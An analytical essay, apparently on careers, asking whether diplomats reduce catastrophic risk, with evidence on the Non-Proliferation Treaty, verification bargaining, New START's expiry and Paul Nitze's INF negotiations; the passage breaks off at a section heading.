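# Diplomacy as a career for reducing catastrophic risks: how diplomats influence policy on weapons and technology

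## What diplomats do, and the case for diplomacy as a way to reduce catastrophic risk

Diplomats manage their government's relations with other governments, which includes bargaining over weapons. In Geneva on 17 August 2026, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, who was chairing talks on biological weapons, asked delegations to confirm draft passages they had already accepted in informal meetings. Someone objected to the first passage, and more objections followed. "We are paid to find language that can be accepted for everybody," Meyer told the room, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a daily record by the observer Richard Guthrie.

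The talks are about how to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1975 under which states may not develop, produce, stockpile or use such weapons. The convention has no verification system, meaning inspections, data exchanges or other ways for parties to check that the others comply. Delegates work from a colour-coded draft. Green marks text agreed in formal session, yellow marks text agreed informally, and square brackets enclose wording that at least one delegation wants but others have not accepted. By late August, the convention's small UN staff put the share of green and yellow text at 93.5 per cent of the draft. This agreement is provisional, because delegations accept each passage on the assumption that they will later accept the whole draft, and if the draft fails, none of them is bound by the passages already agreed. The group's last scheduled session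 was to run from 7 to 11 December 2026. On its first day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates by video that biological weapons could bring "a catastrophe from which the world might never recover", as The Brussels Times reported in *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

That phrase is close to what people mean by a catastrophic risk, which is a danger that could kill a large share of humanity or do damage that later generations cannot repair. The four that matter most for a diplomat's choice of work are nuclear war, an engineered pandemic, war between great powers, and advanced AI that people misuse or that escapes human control. These risks overlap a good deal. A nuclear war would most likely grow out of a great-power war, and Meyer opened the August session by pointing to reports of AI designing viruses that do not occur in nature.

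### Who does diplomatic work

A diplomat is a public official whom a government appoints to represent its foreign policy and interests abroad, according to *Diplomacy*, a career review by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their working lives. *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations*, the United Nations' introduction to the 1961 treaty, traces rules for diplomacy that had been stable for over 200 years. Embassies represent their state, protect its interests and citizens, negotiate with the host government, and observe and report on what happens in the host country.

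Most of this is desk work. Junior and mid-level officers write cables (reports and recommendations to the capital) and prepare their superiors for meetings. Even weapons negotiations can involve work on very small details. On the second day in Geneva, delegates noticed that an earlier conference had asked states to report "biannually", which in English can mean twice a year or once every two years. They checked the versions in the other five official languages, found that all of them meant every other year, and wrote a new phrase.

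Five kinds of people do this work, and they differ in how they get the job, how long they stay and whose orders they follow. The American categories are the best documented, and many other countries have rough equivalents.

Most readers will picture diplomats as career foreign service officers. In the United States, these officers enter by examination, serve a trial period of up to five years and go where the service sends them. Their rank belongs to them rather than to their post, and they must win promotion within a set time or leave (Gill, 2021, *State Department Personnel*). This system produces generalists, whereas civil servants in a foreign ministry usually apply for a particular job at headquarters and tend to stay with one subject, such as the verification of nuclear weapons. Someone who cares about a single danger may be able to work more closely on it as a civil servant, but would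 see less of the world.

Political appointees come in, and normally leave, with the president or minister who chose them for their expertise, connections or loyalty. According to Gill's figures, career officers filled about 70 per cent of ambassadorships in most recent US administrations. But only six of the 75 ambassadors President Trump had named in his second term by March 2026 came from the career service, according to the American Foreign Service Association (AFSA, 2026).

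A special envoy is a person whom a leader names to handle one negotiation, often from outside the career service. The United States Institute of Peace notes that nearly every administration has used envoys for high-stakes conflicts that exceed the State Department's capacity, and that an envoy is effective only if others can see the president's backing. In a May 2025 letter, Meeks (2025), the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, cited a statute that requires Senate consent for envoys who exercise significant authority. A separate provision, the U.S. Code's *Presidential Special Representatives*, lets the president appoint representatives for arms control and nonproliferation with the rank of ambassador, also with Senate consent. Only two of the thirteen envoys and special advisers on a list AFSA updated in February 2026 are career diplomats. The other eleven include Steve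 Witkoff, the property developer whom Trump named for the Middle East.

Staff of international bodies work for the organisation, not for any government. National diplomats act on instructions from their capital, which set out what they may propose, accept or refuse. International staff have no such instructions and no power to object to a text, but they handle the drafts and know the history of the negotiation. In Geneva, they circulated new versions of the draft overnight. Katherine Prizeman, a political affairs officer at the UN's disarmament office, led the substantive support for a five-year negotiation on the security of information technology.

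### What they negotiate

Arms control means agreed limits on the number, type, testing or use of weapons, including their reduction or abolition. Some specialists would find this definition too broad. Johnson (2013), in *Arms control and disarmament diplomacy*, associates the term with the Cold War, when two superpowers used arms control to keep their rivalry stable, and prefers "disarmament" for efforts to reduce and eliminate weapons. The distinction matters for understanding a treaty's purpose, though many treaties did some of both.

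Nonproliferation is the effort to keep weapons, and the materials and knowledge to make them, from spreading to more states or groups. Its central document is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. Five nuclear-armed states promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, and the other members agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept safeguards on their nuclear activities. A lot of nonproliferation work involves no new treaty. For example, a US diplomat in Kazakhstan followed up a car mechanic's tip about uranium for sale.

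Technology governance is broader than either. It covers the rules and understandings that shape how people develop, trade and use a technology, including mostly harmless ones such as gene synthesis and AI. Bargaining is harder here because the same equipment can make vaccines and weapons, and poorer countries do not want to lose the vaccines. This dispute is part of the Geneva talks, where exporting states insist on deciding for themselves what to sell, while importing states want a way to challenge refusals.

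Agreements on any of these subjects also differ in legal form, which determines who can block them. In US usage, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate before the president can ratify it. An executive agreement also binds the country under international law, but the president concludes it without that vote. Mulligan (2023), in *International Law and Agreements*, warns that international lawyers use "treaty" for both. "Legally binding instrument" is the safer general term for any agreement that creates obligations under international law for the states that join it.

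A political declaration is a public commitment that creates no legal obligation, though it may still carry moral and political pressure to comply. It can be made quickly, but a later government can drop it without breaking any law. At the start of the 1990s, Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev made deep cuts in short-range nuclear weapons through matching declarations, which diplomats from both sides had negotiated and which needed no ratification. Johnson recounts that Britain and France then cut their own short-range weapons, although neither had taken part in the talks.

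Many disarmament talks also run under a consensus rule, which lets any participating state block a decision by objecting. Ebo and Prizeman (2026), in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*, stress that consensus is not unanimity. A state can dislike parts of a text, record its complaint and still let the text pass. The United States did this in July 2025 with the final report on information security, dissociating itself from four paragraphs over their references to gender and the UN's development goals. Some governments, most vocally Mexico, complain that the rule has become a veto.

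They had new reason to complain in May 2026, when the five-yearly conference that reviews the NPT failed for the third time in a row. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, attribute the failure to disputes among a few states, including Iran and the United States, over an eight-page outcome document. The conference president, Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, had gone through four drafts.

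### The argument in five premises

The case for becoming a diplomat to help prevent a catastrophe rests on five premises, and there is a serious reason to doubt each of them.

1. *Agreements and understandings between states reduce catastrophic risk.* The doubt is that governments may mostly give up weapons they have already stopped wanting; Johnson, for one, writes that Washington and Moscow pushed through the ban on biological weapons after deciding that these were of no military use.

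2. *Diplomats, and not only leaders and interests, affect whether states reach these agreements and what the agreements say.* Against this, the United States and the Soviet Union kept control of the NPT negotiations by tabling identical drafts and then a joint one, which suggests that power settled the main terms and left other countries' diplomats to work on the rest.

3. *One person does better in the post than the likely replacement.* Foreign services pick from many able applicants, so the next candidate on the list might have written much the same cable and struck much the same deal.

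4. *That person can reach a post that matters in time.* Promotion can take decades, leaders hand many of the best posts to outsiders, and AI and biotechnology may change the danger well before a new recruit is senior enough to act on it.

5. *The effect is for the good.* A diplomat serves a government's policy, and a skilled one may help a government to keep a dangerous advantage or block a useful agreement.

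All five have to hold for the argument to support a particular person choosing this career, but the third and fourth are hard to satisfy together. Posts in which a single person plausibly matters, such as the head of a delegation, attract strong competition, so whoever would otherwise fill them would probably be good too. Posts that are easy to get are often easy because they have little influence in most years. The two conditions would be easier to satisfy together in work on an important subject that few diplomats understand. 80,000 Hours thinks such subjects exist because, it says, most diplomats lack the technical or scientific training needed to deal with newer dangers.

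The fifth premise bears on the third, which is about counterfactual influence, the difference between what happened and what would have happened with the likely replacement in the same post. That difference can be large and harmful. If the policy is bad, an unusually able diplomat does more damage than an average one, so the better a person expects to be at the job, the more closely they should look at what the government wants.

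### Who makes the case, and two models of impact

The fullest statement of the case is the 80,000 Hours review, whose authors have a combined 20 years of experience in US diplomacy. That experience is a reason to trust their account of how diplomacy works, but perhaps also a reason for some caution about how much good they think it does. The roles they rate highest include leading negotiations to prevent or end major wars, serving as ambassador to a key country, advising on nuclear risk, and organising international action on AI and advanced biological weapons. They add that much of a diplomat's value lies in avoiding missteps and keeping stubborn problems from becoming crises. This may well be true, but it is nearly impossible to check because there is no record of who prevented a crisis that never happened.

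The review's named examples are mixed evidence. Richard Holbrooke, who persisted in negotiations before the 1995 accords that ended the Bosnian war, plausibly made a difference. Prudence Bushnell tried to prevent the Rwandan genocide but did not succeed. Susan Rice and Mike Pompeo held senior political appointments when they did what the review credits them with, and the evidence on Pompeo is his own account. These examples bear on the second premise, that individuals can affect outcomes, but they are much weaker evidence of what a 25-year-old about to sit the entrance examination could achieve. The review acknowledges much of this. It warns that many diplomats will get assignments of little geopolitical weight, that a junior officer is a "cog in the machine", and that a country's priorities may clash with the diplomat's own values.

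There are two models of how a diplomat does good. In the first, the diplomat improves relations between states in general. An officer who keeps communication open with a rival government, or explains its politics accurately to people at home, makes war a little less likely and makes it easier to cooperate on whatever problem comes next. This approach doesn't require guessing which danger will matter in twenty years, but the officer may never know whether the work had any effect.

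In the second model, the diplomat works on one specific danger, such as an Iranian nuclear weapon or the misuse of biology. This makes it easier to identify results that would not have happened otherwise. But it is a narrower bet, because a diplomat who spends ten years on nonproliferation has gained little if nonproliferation is the wrong strategy.

Which premises matter most depends on the model. Work on general relations depends on a broad reading of the first premise, in which informal understandings and familiarity between governments reduce danger even without a signed agreement. Testing that claim would require comparisons across many countries and many years, since no single negotiation could confirm or refute it. Work on a specific danger depends more on the fourth premise, because a specialist in biological weapons needs to hold one of a small number of posts while the text is still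 being negotiated.

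## Whether arms control agreements reduce the danger

About 190 countries belong to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Only North Korea has withdrawn, and no country has managed to make nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. This record is less impressive than it looks, because most members had no plans for a bomb when they joined, so their promise not to build one was easy to keep.

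The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom raised this objection to treaties in general in 1996. They argued that governments mostly sign agreements that require little more than they would have done anyway, so high compliance may only mean that the agreements are shallow. The underlying problem is selection, since the countries that join a treaty already differed from those that stayed out, and that difference may explain how they behave afterwards.

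A hypothetical example shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose there are 100 countries. Eighty have little interest in nuclear weapons, and each has a 1 per cent chance of starting a weapons programme in any year. The other twenty are tempted, and each has a 10 per cent chance. A treaty then opens for signature, but it does not change any country's chance of starting a programme. Most of the uninterested countries sign it, and most of the tempted ones do not.

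| | Signers | Non-signers |
|---|---|---|
| Uninterested countries (1% a year) | 76 | 4 |
| Tempted countries (10% a year) | 4 | 16 |
| Average chance of starting a programme in a year | 1.45% | 8.2% |

Non-signers are more than five times as likely as signers to start a programme, even though the treaty in this example has no effect. The same comparison can also hide a treaty's success. If the treaty cut the four tempted signers' chance of starting a programme from 10 per cent to 2, the average for all 80 signers would fall only from 1.45 to 1.05 per cent, because the other 76 were already unlikely to start one. It would be more useful to compare tempted countries that signed with tempted countries that did not, but tempted governments have good reason to hide that they are tempted.

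A treaty can still reduce the danger even if it mostly attracts governments that already intended to comply. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *Constraining Power of International Treaties*, argue that joining a treaty imposes burdens, such as the effort of ratification, that governments generally accept only if they intend to comply. If so, neighbours can treat joining as evidence of that intention, and neighbours who are less afraid have less reason to want a bomb of their own. This evidence is imperfect for nuclear weapons, since Iraq and Libya both ran secret weapons programmes while they were members of the NPT.

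### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty has achieved

The five nuclear powers recognised under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty are the states that tested a weapon before 1967. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects the other members, which get access to civilian nuclear technology in return. A member may leave on three months' notice. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three built weapons.

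Researchers have disagreed about whether NPT membership makes a difference. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu counted thirteen statistical studies, of which six found that membership was associated with less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Their own 2016 study tried to account for selection, as a second CSIS essay, *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, explains. They estimated how likely each country was to have ratified the treaty by a given year, based on its other characteristics. They then paired members with very similar non-members and compared how often each group went on to seek nuclear weapons. The estimated chance was 1.14 per cent a year for members and 6.65 per cent for non-members. At those rates, about one in nine members would seek a bomb over a decade, compared with half of non-members.

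That is a large effect, but matching can only correct for what researchers can measure. If they measure temptation poorly, part of the gap in the invented example comes back. Fuhrmann and Lupu found that a factor they had missed would have to be quite strong to reverse the direction of their result, though a weaker one could still shrink it. Another problem is that weapons programmes are secret and few countries have run one, so reclassifying a handful of cases can change a study's result. The CSIS essay calls Fuhrmann and Lupu's study the most credible statistical answer so far, but warns that statistics may never settle the question.

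Protection by an ally may explain some of the restraint credited to the NPT. According to a commentary from Uppsala University (2026), research shows that security guarantees make the countries that receive them much less likely to seek nuclear weapons. Many American allies have both a guarantee and NPT membership. This does little to weaken the first premise, which covers agreements and understandings of every kind, including alliances. It also suggests that a diplomat who keeps an alliance credible may prevent proliferation as effectively as one who works on the NPT. According to the commentary, the guarantees are now eroding, and Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, has hinted that his country might consider a nuclear weapon of its own.

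The treaty also seems to work better at some times than others. A study summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative, an academic project, found that the nonproliferation regime discourages countries from starting a programme but makes countries that already have one less likely to give it up. Using data from 1968 to 2010, the political scientist Kaplow found that members are more likely to seek nuclear weapons when there have been more violations in recent years. If that is right, stopping one violation also helps prevent others, because each violation weakens other members' reasons to comply.

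This evidence makes it likely that the NPT has prevented some countries from seeking a bomb, though the effect is probably smaller than the nearly sixfold difference Fuhrmann and Lupu estimated.

### What happens with treaties in general

The broadest evidence is much less encouraging. Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* summarises a 2022 review they and colleagues published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The team looked for every quantitative study of the effects of treaties among more than two countries. One member told Nautilus, in the interview *Do International Treaties Work*, that they searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies, of which 82 gave enough detail to pool in a meta-analysis. These covered 53 treaties. Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human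 rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no significant effect in the intended direction.

The result is a fair warning against assuming that a signed treaty does some good, but it is weaker evidence about weapons treaties than it seems. The review left out agreements between two countries, so it did not cover any of the US–Russian nuclear treaties. It also converted every result to a Z-statistic, which measures how clearly an effect stands out from chance. Attempts to build nuclear weapons are so rare that a treaty could prevent several and still produce a low Z-statistic. Poirier and Hoffman themselves acknowledge that many treaties may have lacked good studies, so the result does not show that those treaties failed.

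Their findings about design need similar care. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, seemed to help. Oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. That result may not apply to arms control, where much of the bargaining is about inspections, because the estimate pools very different arrangements. A committee that reads governments' reports on their own human rights records has little in common with a team that counts warheads on a missile.

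The review also found weaker effects for treaties negotiated by larger groups of countries. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that wording gets diluted when more governments have to agree. Effects were larger when studies measured them at signature instead of at ratification or later. They think this may mean that the negotiating process itself changes what governments do, but the same pattern could appear if governments tend to change course first and sign afterwards.

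### Why inspections are hard to agree

Even if some arms control agreements work, there are few of them. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this is because inspectors who see enough to detect cheating may also see things that would help their own country win a war. They think the usual explanation, fear of cheating, is incomplete. Arming is expensive for both sides, so both should prefer a well-inspected deal, and a government could remove the fear of cheating by letting inspectors look anywhere.

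They set this out as a bargaining model. One country might secretly build a weapon, and its rival offers concessions if it refrains. Leaving out a discount for delay, the first country will keep a deal only if

$$[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; \lambda G - k$$

Here λ is the chance that a period of secret work produces the weapon, and τ is the chance that the rival detects the work if it has not yet succeeded. S is the value the deal saves by avoiding arming or conflict, which is also the most the rival can offer as a reward. G is the cheater's gain from having the weapon rather than being caught and punished, and k is the cost of the secret work. The left side is the reward the cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

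Suppose that λ is 0.1, G is 50, k is 1 and S is 10, in whatever units the two governments care about. Cheating then has an expected gain of 4 and an expected loss of 1 + 9τ, so the deal holds only if τ, the chance of detection, is at least one in three. The rival needs inspectors if satellites and spies provide only a one-in-five chance of detection, but not if they already provide one in three.

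The second condition is that inspections must not reveal too much about the inspected country. At some level of access, the rival learns so much about bases, defences or leaders that it would do better to break the deal and exploit what it has seen. If this happens only when the chance of detecting cheating exceeds 60 per cent, any arrangement that puts the chance between 33 and 60 per cent will satisfy both sides, but if it happens at 25 per cent, no arrangement will. Without this second condition, a deal would always be possible in the model, however tempting the weapon, because perfect monitoring would let the rival see cheating at once and respond just as it would have without a deal.

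Iraq is the most painful of their cases. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both hiding weapons programmes and protecting Saddam. The United States was supporting coup attempts, and the CIA had already placed people in inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, but it kept blocking visits to these sites, and senior American officials took the obstruction as proof of guilt. Coe and Vaynman argue that if openness had not threatened Saddam's safety, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. Their claim about the war is bold, because the United States had other reasons to want Saddam gone.

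Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which take years to build in shipyards that spies can watch. They failed to limit aircraft and armies, where checking compliance would have required inspectors. Britain objected to inspections partly because they would have revealed how small its military stores were, and France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it.

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty shows how the conflict can ease. It banned a whole class of land-based missiles, many of them on mobile launchers that satellites could easily miss. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. In the second round of talks, it asked for access to a single production plant and devised a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile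 was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders decided that their generals had been protecting bureaucratic waste more than military secrets.

This account is probably a little too neat. Coe and Vaynman chose the cases, and they treat domestic opposition as mostly a result of the inspection problem, whereas some earlier scholars saw domestic politics as the main obstacle. But it explains well why governments have limited battleships and missile silos, which are big and easy to count, and have done much less about things that are small or look like civilian equipment. This makes work on biological weapons harder, and verifying limits on AI raises a similar problem. A large part of the job in either field is likely to be finding ways to check compliance without exposing secrets.

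### New START and what came after it

The United States and Russia are the hardest test of the first premise, because they have the largest arsenals and had the strongest reasons to compete. In the mid-1980s the world had around 70,000 nuclear warheads, nearly all American or Soviet. Today each country has a little over 5,000, according to estimates in AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026).

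It is hard to say how much of this fall the treaties caused. The steepest cuts came around the end of the Cold War, when both governments had lost much of their reason to keep such arsenals, and some came through the matching declarations of 1991, without any treaty. *Why Arms Control?* (Wolfsthal, 2020) says that verified agreements "arguably prevented the nuclear arms racing from getting worse" and helped both sides back away from the brink. This is difficult to test because nobody can observe the arms race that would have happened without them. The treaties did clearly set ceilings and let each side check the other's numbers.

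New START, which entered into force in 2011, was the last of them. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, meaning warheads ready for use on long-range missiles and bombers. It also limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and to 800 launchers and bombers in total, including those not in service. The treaty did not limit warheads in storage. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*, a think-tank paper, points out that it also left out Russia's shorter-range weapons and some of the new exotic ones President Putin had announced. So most of the 5,000 warheads on each side were outside the limits.

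Its verification system was a practical answer to Coe and Vaynman's problem. Each missile and bomber had a unique identifier. The two governments exchanged full data twice a year and notified each other when they moved or converted weapons. Each could also make up to 18 inspections a year at short notice. On some visits, inspectors picked one missile and counted its warheads, which stayed under covers that hid their design, so the inspectors could confirm the number but learn little else.

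Verification under New START deteriorated before the treaty expired. The United States and Russia stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In 2021 they extended the treaty for five years, the longest extension it permitted. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 but said it would keep to the numerical limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

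Nothing binding has replaced New START. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. Putin had offered to keep observing the old limits for a year if Washington did the same, according to a report for the Russian state outlet Vesti (Mamrov, *Гатилов*, 2026). The United States declined, saying it wanted a better agreement that included China (Kommersant, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In late September, the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, complained that negotiations should already have started, because they would need long, meticulous work by experts (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

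On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". Their joint statement set out no steps towards limits on arsenals (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026) and gave no date for the dialogue (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). China has long refused three-way reductions, arguing that its arsenal, of somewhat more than 600 warheads, is far smaller than those of the United States and Russia. In one faint sign of movement, Xi's remarks before the meeting left out China's usual condition that Washington and Moscow must first make deep cuts, as the Arms Control Association noticed.

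It is too early to tell whether New START, which expired in February, was holding back the United States or Russia. Putting stored warheads back on missiles takes time, and without inspections and data exchanges, each government has to rely on satellites and spies to find out whether the other is doing it.

### Whether restraint brings restraint

Some critics think arms control rests on a mistake about why rivals arm. In 1979 the US defence secretary, Harold Brown, told Congress that the Soviet Union had kept building whether the United States built or cut. Similarly, a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that hostile governments will not limit weapons they consider critical to their political goals (NIPP, 2026). It adds that Washington grows so attached to the negotiating process that it plays down violations and keeps to agreements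 long after the other side has stopped. The paper draws on the strategist Colin Gray, who argued that the rivals who most need arms control are, for that very reason, unable to achieve it. His argument is a more pessimistic form of the selection problem, since it implies that agreements come about mostly where there was little danger.

The critics are right that much of China's build-up took place while New START was limiting the United States. This is evidence against leading by example, but China was not a party to the treaty, so we can learn little from its build-up about whether a negotiated limit restrains the countries that accept it.

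A negotiated limit, unlike unilateral restraint, is also conditional. Each side gives something up because the other does, and can stop if the other cheats. In Coe and Vaynman's model, even a government with aggressive aims would rather secure the same concessions without paying for the weapons, and if monitoring is good enough, neither side needs to trust the other. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, concludes from history that governments have pursued arms control to disarm, to make a crisis more stable or to gain an advantage, and that the agreements that succeeded served several of these purposes at once. The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences served all three over its lifetime. If that is right, diplomats can reach agreement with a rival that lacks good intentions by finding terms that each government wants for its own reasons.

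The critics have a stronger case about violations. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a missile that the INF Treaty banned. Five years of complaints failed to bring Russia back into compliance, and the United States withdrew in 2019. It had detected the violation, but neither government had a penalty, short of giving up the treaty, that would make the other change course.

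## How instructions limit a diplomat, and what freedom remains

Time's *A Soviet Walkout* reports that on 16 November 1983 Paul Nitze, the chief American negotiator on medium-range nuclear missiles, received instructions to reject a Soviet offer outright. It was an important decision, but Washington made it, and anyone on the delegation could have delivered the refusal. Much diplomacy is like this. To support the second premise, that diplomats affect whether states reach agreements and what the agreements say, we need cases in which a diplomat did more than carry a message.

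A diplomat influences an outcome if they could realistically have made a different choice that would have changed it. This is a weaker test than counterfactual influence, which also requires that the diplomat's likely replacement would have chosen differently. Carrying messages hardly ever meets even the weaker test, but a diplomat can also shape their instructions, use the discretion those instructions leave, or exceed them. Nitze did all three in Geneva between 1981 and 1983.

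Nitze began working on his instructions before the talks opened. European leaders disliked the American term "theater nuclear forces" because it suggested that a nuclear war could be confined to Europe. Nitze got Washington to rename the subject "intermediate-range nuclear forces", or INF, according to the chapter *A Walk in the Woods, 1981–1984* in the biography *America's Cold Warrior*. The change was substantive because the new name defined the weapons by their range rather than their location.

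Diplomats are free to decide whatever their instructions leave open. A presidential directive held by the Reagan Library authorised Nitze to explore limits on aircraft "in general terms", which left him to decide how to raise the subject and how far to press it. Diplomats exceed their instructions when they offer something their government has not approved and hope that it will approve afterwards. Nitze did this once, in July 1982, and it is the best-known test of how far a negotiator can go alone.

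### How a government writes its instructions

A national position on a weapons question often starts as a cable from an embassy or delegation. An officer in the foreign ministry turns the cable's recommendation into a draft, and officials responsible for defence, intelligence and, on nuclear matters, energy must accept the wording or ask for changes. The leader's staff settle the remaining disagreements or take them to the leader, and the decision goes back to the delegation as instructions. Until the instructions arrive, the delegation may be unable to agree to anything. It can also use the lack of instructions as a reason to hold out, as critics suspected Russia of doing when it claimed to have none in 2026.

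Arms control needs approval from more agencies than most subjects because it involves the expertise and interests of every major security agency, according to the Brookings Institution's *Arms Control Policy and the National Security Council* (2001). Under President Reagan, committees of assistant secretaries wrote papers on the options. Disputes they could not settle went to a senior group under the national security adviser, and the most important went to a meeting chaired by Reagan. The State Department and the Pentagon disagreed on basic questions so often that the lower committees frequently failed to produce a position, according to *The State Department and Arms Control* (Lind, 1989), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation.

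A memorandum by two White House aides, Kraemer and Linhard, in *Interim Restraint Policy Options Paper*, shows how agencies can influence a policy paper. The director of central intelligence supplied an annex on verification. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the defence secretary's office had to agree on a technical annex about whether American forces would be sufficient, and they held up the package until the night before it went forward. The defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, also sent a separate memo. An agency that dislikes a paper's direction can therefore delay it, write an annex that makes one option look dangerous, or make its case outside the paper.

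The biggest of these fights was over the American opening position on INF. The Soviet Union had been deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach Western Europe but not the United States. In 1979, NATO had decided to station 572 new American missiles in Europe from late 1983, while offering talks that might make them unnecessary. The planned missiles were 108 Pershing IIs, fast ballistic missiles that could hit the western Soviet Union within about eight minutes, and 464 slower cruise missiles.

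Secretary of State Alexander Haig and his aide Richard Burt wanted a deal in which the Soviets would keep fewer SS-20s and NATO would deploy enough missiles to match them in warheads. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, wanted the "zero option", under which the Soviets would scrap all these missiles and NATO would deploy none. After months of argument, Perle won. In *Playing Nuclear Poker*, a 1983 article for Time, Talbott judged Perle more influential on the question than anyone in the cabinet. At the meeting of 13 October 1981, Weinberger predicted that the Soviets would certainly reject the zero option and that Americans would look like "the White Hats" either way. According to the biography, nobody present had both the knowledge and the nerve to challenge Weinberger, because Nitze and Eugene Rostow, the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, were absent.

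Senior diplomats influence their instructions largely by getting into high-level meetings, as Nitze had by early 1987. The Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting* lists sixteen people, starting with Reagan and including Nitze and Edward Rowny, who had led the separate talks on long-range weapons.

Junior diplomats have to influence instructions through the wording of the draft. Peter Swiers, who served in the State Department's politico-military bureau, recalled that the first version of the INF instructions told the delegation to present the zero option and, if the Soviets refused, to thank them and go home. Someone then added a phrase telling the delegation to listen as well to what the Soviets had to say. Swiers thought this was very important because it kept the negotiation going. He told the story in a 1994 interview, included in ADST's collection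 of American diplomats' recollections, *Paul Nitze and A Walk in the Woods* (2016), and did not name the person who added the phrase. The story is plausible, though, because it is hard for another agency to object to listening, and a drafter who knows this can keep talks going that more senior people meant to end.

### Kennan's two reports

A diplomat abroad can also try to change the beliefs of the people who write the instructions. George Kennan tried this twice, with very different results.

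In early 1933 Kennan was a junior official in Riga, while Washington was preparing to recognise the Soviet government. He spent several weeks reading the commercial treaties that Moscow had signed with other countries to see which had protected the other party, and in April he sent home examples of wording to avoid. In November the United States accepted without challenge the kind of wording he had warned against. Kennan suspected that the Roosevelt administration wanted an agreement that would cause little trouble at home and preferred not to dwell on how the Soviets might break it, according to Wheeler (2006), in *International Security Negotiations*.

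In February 1946 Kennan, by then a senior diplomat at the Moscow embassy, sent a cable now known as the Long Telegram. He argued that Soviet leaders did not believe in lasting peaceful coexistence with the capitalist world, and that they ignored "the logic of reason" but were highly sensitive to "the logic of force". He concluded that the United States should contain Soviet power. Many Americans still thought well of their wartime ally, according to ADST's *George Kennan, Containment and the Cold War*. The cable circulated widely in Washington, Kennan published a version of the argument under the name "X" in July 1947, and containment became the basis of American policy.

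Some of the most senior people in Washington had been losing patience for a year before Kennan's cable arrived, so the usual lesson, that one well-argued cable can redirect a great power, is probably too strong. Wheeler quotes an account in which Roosevelt, weeks before his death in 1945, said privately, "We can't do business with Stalin." Kennan made a real contribution by giving such people an explanation for what they were seeing and a policy to go with it, but he did not have to overcome much resistance. The 1933 report was arguably more practical, since it dealt with the exact wording of an agreement then in preparation, but it failed because nobody in charge wanted to hear it.

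### What a superior has to fear from a negotiator

In economics, a "principal–agent problem" can arise when a superior (the principal) relies on a subordinate (the agent) who knows more about the work and may want something else. A president and a negotiator are a good example. After months with the other delegation, the negotiator has some idea which of its refusals are bluffs, but the president mostly has to take the negotiator's word for it. The negotiator may also care more than the president does about getting an agreement, if only because that is the negotiator's job.

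Lind's paper is essentially a long complaint about this problem from the principal's side. Lind accuses State Department officials of diluting a position on Soviet missiles that Reagan had approved, encouraging allies to protest against decisions they disliked, and using scientists' meetings to float ideas that Reagan had turned down. Lind wanted the department curbed and often infers its motives, so the charges should be read with some caution. But White House staff had similar worries. In 1983 they learned only afterwards that American officials had proposed improvements to the emergency hotline to the Soviets. They complained to both State and Defense and asked for written instructions to guide the conversations, according to a memo at the Reagan Library.

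A government can choose a diplomat who wants the same things it does, put officials from rival agencies on the delegation, punish disobedience, or write very narrow instructions. Narrow instructions are the most obvious remedy, but they can prevent agreement. If each side has told its negotiator to accept only its own opening offer, there may be a compromise that both governments would prefer to failure, but neither negotiator can look for it and neither government will learn that it exists. This was roughly the position in Geneva by the summer of 1982. Nitze had almost no room to explore a compromise, and his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, also worked under narrow instructions from Moscow, according to Time.

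### The walk in the woods

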